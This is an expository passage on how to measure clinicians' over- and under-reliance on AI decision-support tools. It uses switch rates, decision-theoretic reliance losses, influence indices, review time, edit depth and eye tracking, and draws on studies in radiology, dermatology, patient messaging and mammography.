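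Clinicians can misjudge many flags even when their acceptance rate equals the share of flags that are correct. If 80 of 100 flags are correct and clinicians accept 80, they may have judged every flag correctly, or they may have accepted all 20 false flags and rejected 20 of the 80 true ones, which is the worst result compatible with those figures.

The bound can show that most of the flags clinicians accepted were false, even when a high override rate suggests mistrust. At the low-prevalence hospital described earlier, only 9 of 108 flags were correct. If the radiologists there accepted 22 flags and rejected 86, their override rate would be 80%, but at least 13 of the 22 accepted flags would be false. The same reasoning works for negative outputs. At the stroke centre, 810 of the 820 unflagged scans showed no blockage. If radiologists reported 816 of the 820 as clear, they missed at least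 6 of the 10 blockages that the software had missed.

This measure depends on an accurate positive predictive value, which should come from the same hospital, period and software version as the recorded decisions. A manufacturer's figure from a population with more disease will be too high. The value also needs an independent reference standard. If the hospital treats the signed report as the truth, a flag counts as correct whenever the radiologist accepted it, so the difference between the acceptance rate and the positive predictive value is always zero.

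If experts review 200 flags and find 80% correct, the margin of sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. A gap of 12 points would probably be real, but a gap of 4 might be due to chance.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial decision support, lists three possible criteria for excessive reliance. One is that people accept the system's suggestions at a rate higher than its accuracy. An analyst who has an overall accuracy figure can apply this criterion without knowing which outputs were right, but the other two require that knowledge. The second criterion is that people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The third is that they give up correct answers for wrong advice more readily than wrong answers for correct advice, which also requires a record of their first judgement. Clinician B meets this third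 criterion, with rates of 62.5% and 35% respectively.

The bound cannot reveal why a false flag got through, since the radiologist might have made the same mistake without the software.

### Following too much and choosing badly

All the measures so far score a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. Suppose that when the AI contradicts the radiologist on a certain kind of scan, it is right nine times out of ten, and nothing visible distinguishes the tenth case. The radiologist's best policy is to follow the AI every time, but one in ten of those decisions would still count as over-reliance under the usual definition.

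Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of reliance mixes two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right in general, or they may be unable to tell whether it is right in a particular case. Mixing them leads to an apparent contradiction in published experiments. When people using AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who examine such results often find that most of the losses came from accepting wrong recommendations, which they call over-reliance.

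Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when it differs from their own judgement, which is in effect the switch rate. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would choose, given the case, the first judgement and the AI output, and knowing how reliable that judgement and output are for such cases. Over-reliance is reliance above that level and under-reliance is reliance below it, so both terms describe a pattern over many cases. Elsewhere in this section, they apply to single decisions.

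The framework then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following oneself.
- The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score anyone could reach while switching exactly as often as the real person did.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

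From these come two losses, both measured against the most that choosing case by case could add:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Clinicians A and B show the difference. If each correct decision earns one point and the scans contain enough information for an ideal reader to get all 100 disagreements right, the benchmark is 100. The baseline is 60, the score from always following the AI. Someone limited to 46 switches could score at most 86, by making all 46 where the AI was right and keeping the 40 judgements that were already correct.

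Both clinicians therefore have a reliance loss of (100 − 86) ÷ 40, or 0.35. They switch in 46% of disagreements, when the ideal is 60%. Their discrimination losses are (86 − 66) ÷ 40, or 0.5, for A and (86 − 36) ÷ 40, or 1.25, for B. Persuading B to follow the software more often would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of B's two losses. To reduce the discrimination loss, B needs help recognising which advice is good.

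The scores can weight errors by their consequences, so a hospital could count a missed stroke ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The resulting losses show how much a departure from the "appropriate" level of reliance matters, which a comparison of switch rates does not. For example, if the AI and the clinician were equally poor at some task, any level of reliance would produce about the same result, and the departure would hardly matter.

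Campagner and colleagues object that this approach covers whether people adopt correct recommendations but not whether they reject wrong ones. The objection is partly valid for the reliance level alone. It seems mistaken about the framework as a whole, because every wrong recommendation someone accepts lowers their actual score and so raises one of the two losses.

A more serious difficulty is that a hospital can't compute the benchmark from its logs. Experimenters can compute it because they chose the cases and know the answers, but a hospital would have to estimate how well an ideal reader could have done with each scan. The assumption that every scan was readable favoured neither clinician, but if some were too blurred for anyone to read, the benchmark would be lower and part of the discrimination loss would have been unavoidable.

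### What 223 dermatologists did with the advice

Küper and colleagues published enough detail about their dermatologist experiment to try these measures on real decisions. Each participant rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers had made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 images, and the participants knew it was about 80% accurate. A rating counted as correct if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. Ratings in between counted as wrong.

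| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Cases | Share of 5,352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | 53.2% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | 0.1% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | 23.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | 9.1% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | 0.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | 10.1% |

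The rate of correct switching was 10.0% (139 of 1,384), and the rate of correct self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569). Küper and colleagues reasonably conclude that the dermatologists relied heavily on themselves and little on the AI. Their caution limited their accuracy, which rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas accepting every AI rating would have given 79%. The participants knew how accurate the AI was but may well not have known that their own first answers were right less than two-thirds of the time.

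The counts also suggest that the dermatologists did worse than chance at choosing when to change their answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 10.0% of cases, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 14.4%. They still gained slightly overall, because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements. Their net gain was 57 correct answers, compared with an expected gain of about 92 if they had changed the same number of answers in randomly chosen disagreements.

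The scoring rule may explain part of this. A dermatologist who moved the slider from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion lost a correct answer, even though 55 still leans towards malignant. One who began at 20 had to move more than 40 points to gain a correct answer. Weight of advice, which uses the full slider, gave the opposite result. Participants moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice (Cohen's *d* of 0.1). The safer conclusion is that these dermatologists had little ability to tell good advice from bad, rather than that dermatologists choose worse than chance.

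Participants who reported more trust in the system had higher correct switching but lower correct self-reliance, meaning they accepted more good advice and more bad advice.

The same table shows how much the measured rate of over-reliance depends on its definition. The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologist's final answer was also wrong in 625 of them (56%). In 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was already wrong. In the other 82, the dermatologist changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is 14.4% of the 569 cases in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right. A study that did not record first answers might report the 56% as the rate of over-reliance.

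### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues used a set of measures to assess how much AI changed clinicians' decisions and whether the changes were improvements. They applied the measures to four experiments in which clinicians diagnosed past cases before and after seeing AI advice. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the four samples it describes add up to 314 people.

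The influence index is the clinician's agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus their agreement before seeing it, with both figures adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. A value of zero means that the adjusted agreement did not change after the clinician saw the advice.

They also propose two measures of bias. Each compares the odds of two outcomes, where the odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it:

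automation bias = odds of giving up a right judgement for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right judgement against wrong advice

self-anchoring bias = odds of keeping a wrong judgement against right advice ÷ odds of giving up a wrong judgement for right advice

| Experiment | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
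| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for this approach because they show a difference that can't be seen from final agreement alone. Final agreement was almost the same for spinal X-rays and knee MRI, but the X-ray advice changed many decisions and the MRI advice changed very few. Most of the MRI agreement was there before the radiologists saw the advice.

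Some of these figures are uncertain, however. The X-ray experiment had 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, so its index is based on 84 decisions. In the MRI experiment, the paper's subgroup index values range from 0.03 to 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with an overall value of zero, so "little influence" is probably a better description than "none".

The bias measures also need careful reading. An automation bias of 1 means that clinicians gave up right judgements as often as they kept them, which would be alarming in a hospital, yet Campagner and colleagues take a value of 1 or less to mean that there is no significant sign of the problem. The formula gives about 0.16 for the dermatologists' counts, although they gave up one in seven of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Their self-anchoring bias would be about 11.4, higher than in any of the four experiments.

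One of the paper's reasons for preferring these ratios to the paired measures is that they use every case, whereas correct self-reliance uses only the cases where the clinician's judgement was right and the advice was wrong. The extra cases add almost no information, because the precision of such a ratio depends mainly on its smallest counts, which come from the same disagreements between clinician and device that the paired measures use.

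Another measure is meant to summarize reliance in one number. Appropriate reliance is defined here as the share of all cases in which the clinician responded well to the AI. This includes cases in which the clinician correctly switched to the AI's answer, correctly kept their own, or, rarely, reached the right answer after both had started wrong. Cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed count only if the clinician's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong.

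This makes the score highly sensitive to confidence ratings. The dermatologists' decisions would score 12% if their confidence had never shifted in the right direction when the AI agreed with them, and 75% if it always had. A doctor who is right and already fully confident cannot become more confident, so an AI output that confirms the diagnosis counts as a failure.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, applied the same formula to the same group of experiments and reported a pooled value of 0.28, whereas Campagner and colleagues reported 0.51. The gap is widest for the ECG experiment, at 0.17 in one paper and 0.52 in the other. On Cabitza and colleagues' proposed grading scale, the lower value is "insufficient" and the higher one is "very good". Hospitals should not use that scale to judge their staff until someone explains the difference.

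The main finding of Cabitza and colleagues does not depend on this score. Clinicians gave way to the AI in 28% of disagreements and otherwise kept their own answer. In every experiment except the small X-ray one, they kept wrong answers against correct advice more often than they changed them. When the advice was wrong, they kept right answers much more often than they gave them up. The paper's text and summary table give different pooled values for both biases, but the direction is the same. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger obstacle than misuse. That may hold for second opinions in online questionnaires, with AI that was 70% to 80% accurate and no patient waiting, but their results don't establish that it holds on a night shift.

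A single score for appropriate reliance also tends to rise whenever people follow the AI more, provided the AI is right more often than wrong. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that participants became better at telling correct advice from incorrect. This is a good reason to report how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice.

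### What studies usually measure

Few clinical studies report enough to compute any of these measures. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Of these, 33 measured performance (such as diagnostic accuracy), 20 measured attitudes (such as trust), and 18 measured what clinicians did with the AI's advice. Only 5 measured all three. Among the 18 studies of what clinicians did, 8 used agreement with the AI and 7 used some form of switching, including 2 that used weight of advice. Two studies specifically measured agreement with wrong advice.

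Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found a similar imbalance in a broader set of 140 studies. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 asked participants to rate it, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 compared trust or reliance with the AI's actual performance. Some studies used more than one method.

The more refined measures come mostly from outside medicine. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 10 of them used correct switching. But 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise. The 45 clinical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review involved clinicians, but only 2 took place in real care, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. So hardly anyone has tested these formulas on routine records, and hospitals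 have no normal values with which to compare their own.

### Advice that clinicians follow in part

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, question whether researchers should put so much weight on these measures. They first argue that reliance is not a binary decision, because a clinician may adopt only part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it without doing what it proposes.

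Suppose an AI recommends a litre of fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for a patient with sepsis. The doctor gives half a litre, withholds the drug and checks the patient again in twenty minutes, sooner than she otherwise would have. If the log records only "accepted" or "rejected", her decision will appear as a rejection, even though the advice changed her treatment in at least two ways.

The paper's other criticisms concern differences between experiments and clinical practice that a switch rate would not capture. A device that gives a second opinion in an experiment may appear in practice as an alert, sometimes after the doctor has already placed the order. The AI may also do only a fraction of the clinician's task. Experiments have shown that wrong AI diagnoses can mislead doctors, but in practice the same wrong diagnosis might prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the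 patient. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for the AI, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

The most direct defense of the measures is that some clinical decisions are binary. A radiology report has to state whether an artery is blocked, and the treatment team acts on that statement. If a false flag led to a false report, it matters little that the radiologist also gained something from the software.

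An analyst can score each component of composite advice separately. For the sepsis doctor, the analyst would calculate a weight of advice for the fluid, if the record shows what she first intended, and note that she rejected the drug. The early check could be a separate outcome. This takes more work and requires someone to decide which components matter, but it needs no new theory. Guo and colleagues' framework can also handle advice that is wrong but useful, provided its scoring rule covers what happened to the patient as well as whether the diagnosis was right.

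Sivaraman and colleagues concede part of this. They suggest making trust and reliance measures more realistic rather than abandoning them entirely. For instance, radiologists in an experiment could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a suggested one. They also warn against applying results from one role of an AI to another. This is a sensible rule for hospitals too, because the switch rate from a second-reader tool does not show how staff treat sepsis alerts.

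Reliance is harder to measure when the device drafts text, such as a letter to a patient, because there is no single correct version. Raees and Papangelis note that reliance measures for generative AI remain largely unexplored, because nearly all existing measures are designed for tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the output. For drafted text, the analyst has to examine what the clinician changed and how much of the draft they could have checked in the time they spent on it.

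## Signs in review time, opened evidence, edits and gaze

Suppose two radiologists accept the same false alarm from an AI device about a blocked artery. The first opens the marked images, follows the artery from end to end and wrongly concludes that it is blocked. The second signs the report four seconds after the alarm appears. The two cases look the same in a count of final decisions, although the first radiologist misjudged a difficult scan and the second can hardly have looked at it.

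Records of the review process can sometimes distinguish such cases. They can also distinguish a doctor who considered a correct flag and rejected it from one who dismissed it unread. A hospital can compute most of these signals the same day, without waiting for a reference standard, but they don't show whether anyone made a mistake. A doctor can accept a wrong output after checking it carefully, or a right one after only a glance. A signal is useful only if the clinicians who show it miss more of the AI's errors than those who don't.

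### Time from display to signature

Review time is the interval between the output's appearance on the screen and the clinician's signature. Analysts usually subtract periods of inactivity, using one of the cut-offs described earlier. For text, they can compare review time with the time it would take to read the draft:

implied reading speed = words in the draft ÷ review time in minutes

A doctor who signs a 400-word summary 20 seconds after it appears would have had to read 1,200 words a minute to finish it, several times a normal speed. The doctor almost certainly did not read all of it in that time, though they may have read it earlier in another window. Long times are harder to interpret. Three minutes would be enough to read the summary, but the doctor may have spent them on the telephone.

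Images have no comparable minimum, so the best baseline is the same clinician's earlier times for similar cases. If a clinician's median review time falls from 50 seconds to 15 over six months, they may be checking less. If they reject most of the AI's flags within two seconds, they may be dismissing them unread. These patterns can also arise because people get faster with practice, experts recognise obvious findings quickly, or a run of easy cases lowers the median.

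Batch signing makes review time look too short or too long, depending on how it is measured. A doctor might read ten notes during the afternoon and sign them all at six o'clock. The gaps between signatures will then be a second or two, while the time from first display to signature will be several hours. An analyst who finds such clusters of signatures should add up the time each note was open.

### Opening the evidence

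Many devices offer something to check the output against, such as the flagged image, a cited laboratory result or the part of a transcript behind a sentence in a note. The signal is how often the clinician opens it:

opening rate = outputs whose evidence the clinician opened before deciding ÷ outputs that offered evidence

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend tracking whether users of language models click on sources. They suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may be a sign of over-reliance, even when the usual measures look acceptable. They did not test this.

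The rate at which clinicians open the evidence is more useful when computed separately for accepted and rejected outputs. Accepting an output without opening the evidence suggests weak checking, and rejecting one without opening it suggests dismissal. A clinician who opens the evidence for 90% of the outputs they reject but only 10% of those they accept may be checking only outputs they already doubt.

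Clinicians often have good reasons not to open the evidence. A doctor who has just taken a patient's history does not need the transcript to know what the patient said. Opening rates also depend on the design of the screen. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), from the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, describes Safe Summarisation, an NHS England prototype that summarises the notes from a hospital stay. The prototype displays the original notes beside the summary, so a doctor can check one against the other without clicking. Conversely, if a viewer opens the flagged image automatically, every doctor's opening rate will be 100%. The lung-clot study recorded hovering over an alert, which is weaker evidence than opening because a pointer can cross an alert by accident.

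### How much of a draft the clinician changes

Edit depth applies to drafted text such as notes and letters. It usually starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

edit depth = words inserted, deleted or substituted ÷ words in the longer version

The result runs from 0% for an unchanged draft to 100% for a complete replacement. Suppose a documentation tool drafts this 25-word note after a consultation:

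"Two days of chest tightness on exertion. No known drug allergies. Takes ramipril 10 mg once daily. Arrange an ECG and review him on Friday."

The patient actually said that he takes 5 mg. Three doctors handle the draft differently.

| Doctor | Change to the draft | Edit depth | Dose in the signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr C | Replaces "10" with "5" | 1 ÷ 25 = 4% | Right |
| Dr D | Deletes "known", "Takes", "once", "Arrange", "an", "him" and the "on" before "Friday" | 7 ÷ 25 = 28% | Wrong |
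| Dr E | None | 0% | Wrong |

Dr D edited seven times as much as Dr C but left the only important error in the note. A rule that treated edit depth below 5% as weak checking would flag Dr E, but it would also flag Dr C, the only doctor who corrected the note.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring edit distance alongside semantic similarity, which compares the meaning of two texts, and computing similarity for sentences as well as paragraphs. Comparing sentences helps to locate a change but doesn't show whether it mattered. For clinical notes, counting changes to doses, drug names, negations and the side of the body would be more informative. By that count, Dr C made one change and the other two made none.

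The share of drafts that clinicians sign unedited, like their rate of agreement with flags, is hard to interpret without knowing the share that were correct. If reviewers find errors in 30% of drafts and clinicians sign 85% unchanged, at least 15% of all drafts entered the record with an error.

Heavy editing may suggest that a clinician distrusts the tool, but it may also mean the drafts are poor. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-generated replies with real ones, based on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the AI's drafts often create more editing work than they save. A doctor who rewrites most of such a draft may be judging it correctly.

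### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would correct known errors in drafted messages. They gave 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). Four of the drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

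The 20 physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of them did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% considered the drafts safe.

These results give a rough idea of how well a lack of edits identifies missed errors. If the ranges describe the four drafts separately, 7 to 9 physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited, and another 4 to 8 edited it without fixing the error. An alarm for unedited drafts would therefore have caught between 47% and 69% of the missed errors. To estimate its false alarms, a hospital would also need to know how many of the 14 sound drafts the physicians rightly left unedited. The experiment was a simulation, but it compares a process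 signal with known errors, which most work on these signals does not.

Results from real clinics differ. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians in a pilot can ignore a draft and write their own reply. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own messages, so some of the edits probably only shortened them, as Dr D's did, and don't show that anyone checked the facts.

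Staff may also leave a draft unused for reasons other than mistrust. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. However, the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff could have used at most 20% of the drafts even if they had used one for every reply. To measure how often staff dismiss drafts, a hospital should count only the messages that someone answered.

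Use also rose from 12% to 20% after the developers refined the instructions given to the model. The change was largest among physicians. The rise suggests that low use was partly a response to the quality of the drafts.

### Oversight over a device's life

As clinicians get used to a reliable device, they may check its output less closely and miss the errors that remain. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took up this problem in the second phase of the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on unsettled questions about AI devices. The phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which is not formal guidance, concludes that human oversight can change over a device's life and that treating it as a fixed safeguard may be inadequate.

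The main example is TORTUS, a tool that transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, which clinicians must review before adding them to the patient's record. In real consultations, its precision was 0.989. To calculate this, the developer split each note into chunks and measured the share supported by the transcript or by any context the clinician had typed in. About one chunk in 90 had no support. If a typical note had 30 chunks, a doctor would encounter an unsupported one about once every three notes. People at an Airlock workshop worried that such consistent performance would lead users to relax.

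The precision of 0.989 doesn't account for omissions, so a note that left out a penicillin allergy could still score a perfect 1. The developer also used a language model to look for unsupported statements that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. With the product's safeguards on, the model found at least one such statement in 20% of real notes. The category is broad and includes, for example, safety advice that the clinician never gave. Still, a doctor who signed every note without reading it would approve many statements that needed checking.

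The TORTUS study measured the quality of the notes but not how carefully doctors reviewed them, so the decline in scrutiny was a prediction by people at the workshop, though a plausible one. The MHRA's programme report describes review time and edit depth as potential indirect indicators of how well users engage with the output. Measuring edit depth would take some planning in a product like TORTUS, which does not routinely store notes or transcripts and keeps those that fail its quality checks for at most 14 days. The software could calculate edit depth when the doctor signs the note and keep only the number, but nobody could then check which words the doctor had changed.

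A workshop on 11 February 2026 discussed the same problem for Safe Summarisation. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants suggested watching for shorter review times and for a decline in feedback, such as the quality ratings that clinicians can give each summary. The feedback rate is easy to compute:

feedback rate = outputs that received a rating, correction or error report ÷ outputs reviewed

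A falling rate of error reports is worrying if the errors have not become rarer. If monthly audits keep finding errors in 3% of summaries while staff reports fall from 20 per 1,000 summaries to 2, staff are either noticing fewer errors or reporting fewer of those they notice. They may have lost interest in the feedback button, or given up on it because nobody replied to their reports. If the audits show that errors have fallen too, the drop in reports may reflect a better product. Clinicians who dismiss the tool altogether will also stop giving feedback, so the rate needs to be read alongside how often they use the summaries.

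The workshop participants cautioned that both signals need careful interpretation because many other things influence how clinicians behave. They also attributed over-reliance to the system, the clinical environment and workflow pressures rather than to individuals. If review times fall across a whole ward in the month that two doctors leave, it makes sense to look at staffing before looking at anyone's attitude to the software.

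These signals remain largely untested. NHS England entered the Airlock hoping to track edit depth and review time on near-real-time dashboards, but its tests used synthetic notes in a virtual hospital. Its team concluded that over-reliance can be measured in principle, but only with real-world data collected over a long period.

### The order of actions

Two clinicians may take the same time and open the same evidence, but in a different order. A simple measure of order is the share of cases in which the clinician examined the patient's images or notes before opening the AI output. Going straight from the output to the signature suggests weak checking, and never opening the output suggests that the clinician dismisses it. However, the software may determine the order. A triage tool, for example, is designed to show the radiologist its flag first.

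Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for more complicated sequences. They recruited 77 people, with an average age of 22, from two universities. None were clinicians at work, and none of the tasks was medical. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared participants' performance with and without the chatbot.

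A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions, switches between pages and pauses of more than three seconds. The analysis then had four steps:

1. The researchers cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and turned every action into a list of 37 numbers describing its type, time and details.
2. A neural network compressed each window into a shorter list of numbers, so that windows with similar sequences of actions ended up close together.
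3. A clustering program grouped the neighbouring windows, which produced 154 clusters.
4. The researchers kept the 54 clusters whose members had consistent over-reliance scores, in both the data that formed the clusters and the data held back for testing. In 18 of them, over-reliance was significantly high or low.

They interpreted these clusters as five patterns.

| Behaviour | Participants with high over-reliance | Participants with low over-reliance |
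|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
| Starting | No distinctive pattern | Read the task closely at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to its answer for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then completed the ranking alone |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and moved long passages | Went to particular words and changed them |
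| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

The last pattern is a reason not to treat long review times as proof of careful checking. These participants suspected that something was wrong and spent time on it, but they asked the chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors with convincing explanations. One participant said they disagreed with it at first but were then persuaded. A doctor who doubts a summary and asks the same software to confirm it may likewise spend several minutes without checking it independently. The pattern came from only nine participants.

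Unlike most proposals for process signals, this study linked behaviour to known errors, but it did not produce a detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data for a predictive model. They gave every window in a task the participant's score for the whole task, so a cluster shows how people with high scores tended to behave, not when someone accepted an error. Time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could have produced the same behaviour.

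The patterns may not carry over to hospitals either. Repeated pasting was a sign of over-reliance when people planned a trip, but a doctor may paste the same correct instructions into twenty discharge letters. To use this method, a hospital would have to record its own clinicians working on cases with known errors, then test the resulting patterns on a separate group of clinicians.

### Where clinicians look

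Eye tracking measures attention more directly than clicks do. A camera follows the eyes, and software identifies fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one place. The analyst defines areas of the screen, such as the X-ray and the AI's list of findings, then measures the number and total duration of fixations in each area and how often the gaze moves between areas. Accepting a finding without looking at the part of the image that the AI marked would suggest that the clinician is checking too little, while never looking at the AI's findings would suggest that the clinician is dismissing them.

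Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (2024), tracked dentists as they examined X-rays for tooth decay. For some images, the dentists could switch AI markings on and off. All the dentists used the markings. On average, they first switched them on 44% of the way through the task and had them on for 24% of their viewing time. A typical dentist therefore looked at the image unaided first, although the timing varied widely.

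With AI available, the median number of fixations on the parts of the screen around the X-ray rose from 10.6 to 20.9. Across the experiment, the dentists' gaze moved 912 times from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray and 896 times back. On images without AI support, the corresponding counts were 131 and 127. Someone comparing each finding with the image would be expected to look back and forth like this. But the study examined usability and did not analyse the dentists' clinical decisions, so it does not show whether those who looked back and forth more also caught more of the AI's mistakes.

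A lack of fixations can also have ordinary explanations. Castner and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts found relevant areas faster than novices, and obvious abnormalities needed fewer fixations than subtle ones. Because eye trackers are imprecise, the researchers extended each marked area by 3 degrees of visual angle (about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away) and counted a fixation in two overlapping areas towards both. This margin makes it hard to tell whether a dentist was looking at a small patch of decay or at the tooth beside it. Even an exact position would not show whether the dentist recognised the decay.

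## Over-reliance: what happens when the AI is wrong

Experimenters know which AI outputs were wrong, but hospitals rarely do. In the standard experiment, clinicians judge a set of cases with and without AI. Some of the AI outputs are wrong, either because the researchers planted errors or because they picked cases on which a real system fails. The researchers measure over-reliance by how much accuracy clinicians lose on those cases when they use the AI.

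Researchers measure what clinicians would decide without AI in several ways. Some show the same clinicians the same cases twice, weeks apart, though people sometimes change their answers between sittings for no clear reason. Others ask for an answer just before the AI output appears, which may make clinicians more likely to stick to their first answer. A randomised trial can avoid both problems by giving two groups different advice, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

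Most of these experiments contain far more AI errors than a clinician would see in practice. Someone who reads 60 cases with a device that errs 2% of the time will see about one error, which is too few to measure over-reliance.

### Wrong flags and missing flags

A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as reporting a blocked artery because of a false flag. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it.

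Commission errors are easier to find afterwards than omission errors. In the earlier stroke centre example, an expert could recheck every flag that a radiologist accepted, at most 180 scans. The omission errors are among the 820 unflagged scans. A missed blockage there leaves the same record as a correctly cleared scan, so someone would have to reread all 820 or wait for patients to return.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women without cancer. It was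 right about the other 26 women with cancer and 6 without.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. But among the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers wrongly recalled fewer of them when using AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper in *Radiology*, describes one case that suggests an explanation for this surprising improvement. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. The AI's marks on that mammogram had suspicion scores of just 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers.

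The readers may also simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study can't rule this out because no group read the cases twice without AI. There is some evidence against it in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), which quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

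The changes in gaze were very small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Average fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes the shortening to the missed cancers, but the study's abstract attributes it to the false marks. Either way, a hospital could not use changes this small to flag a single reading.

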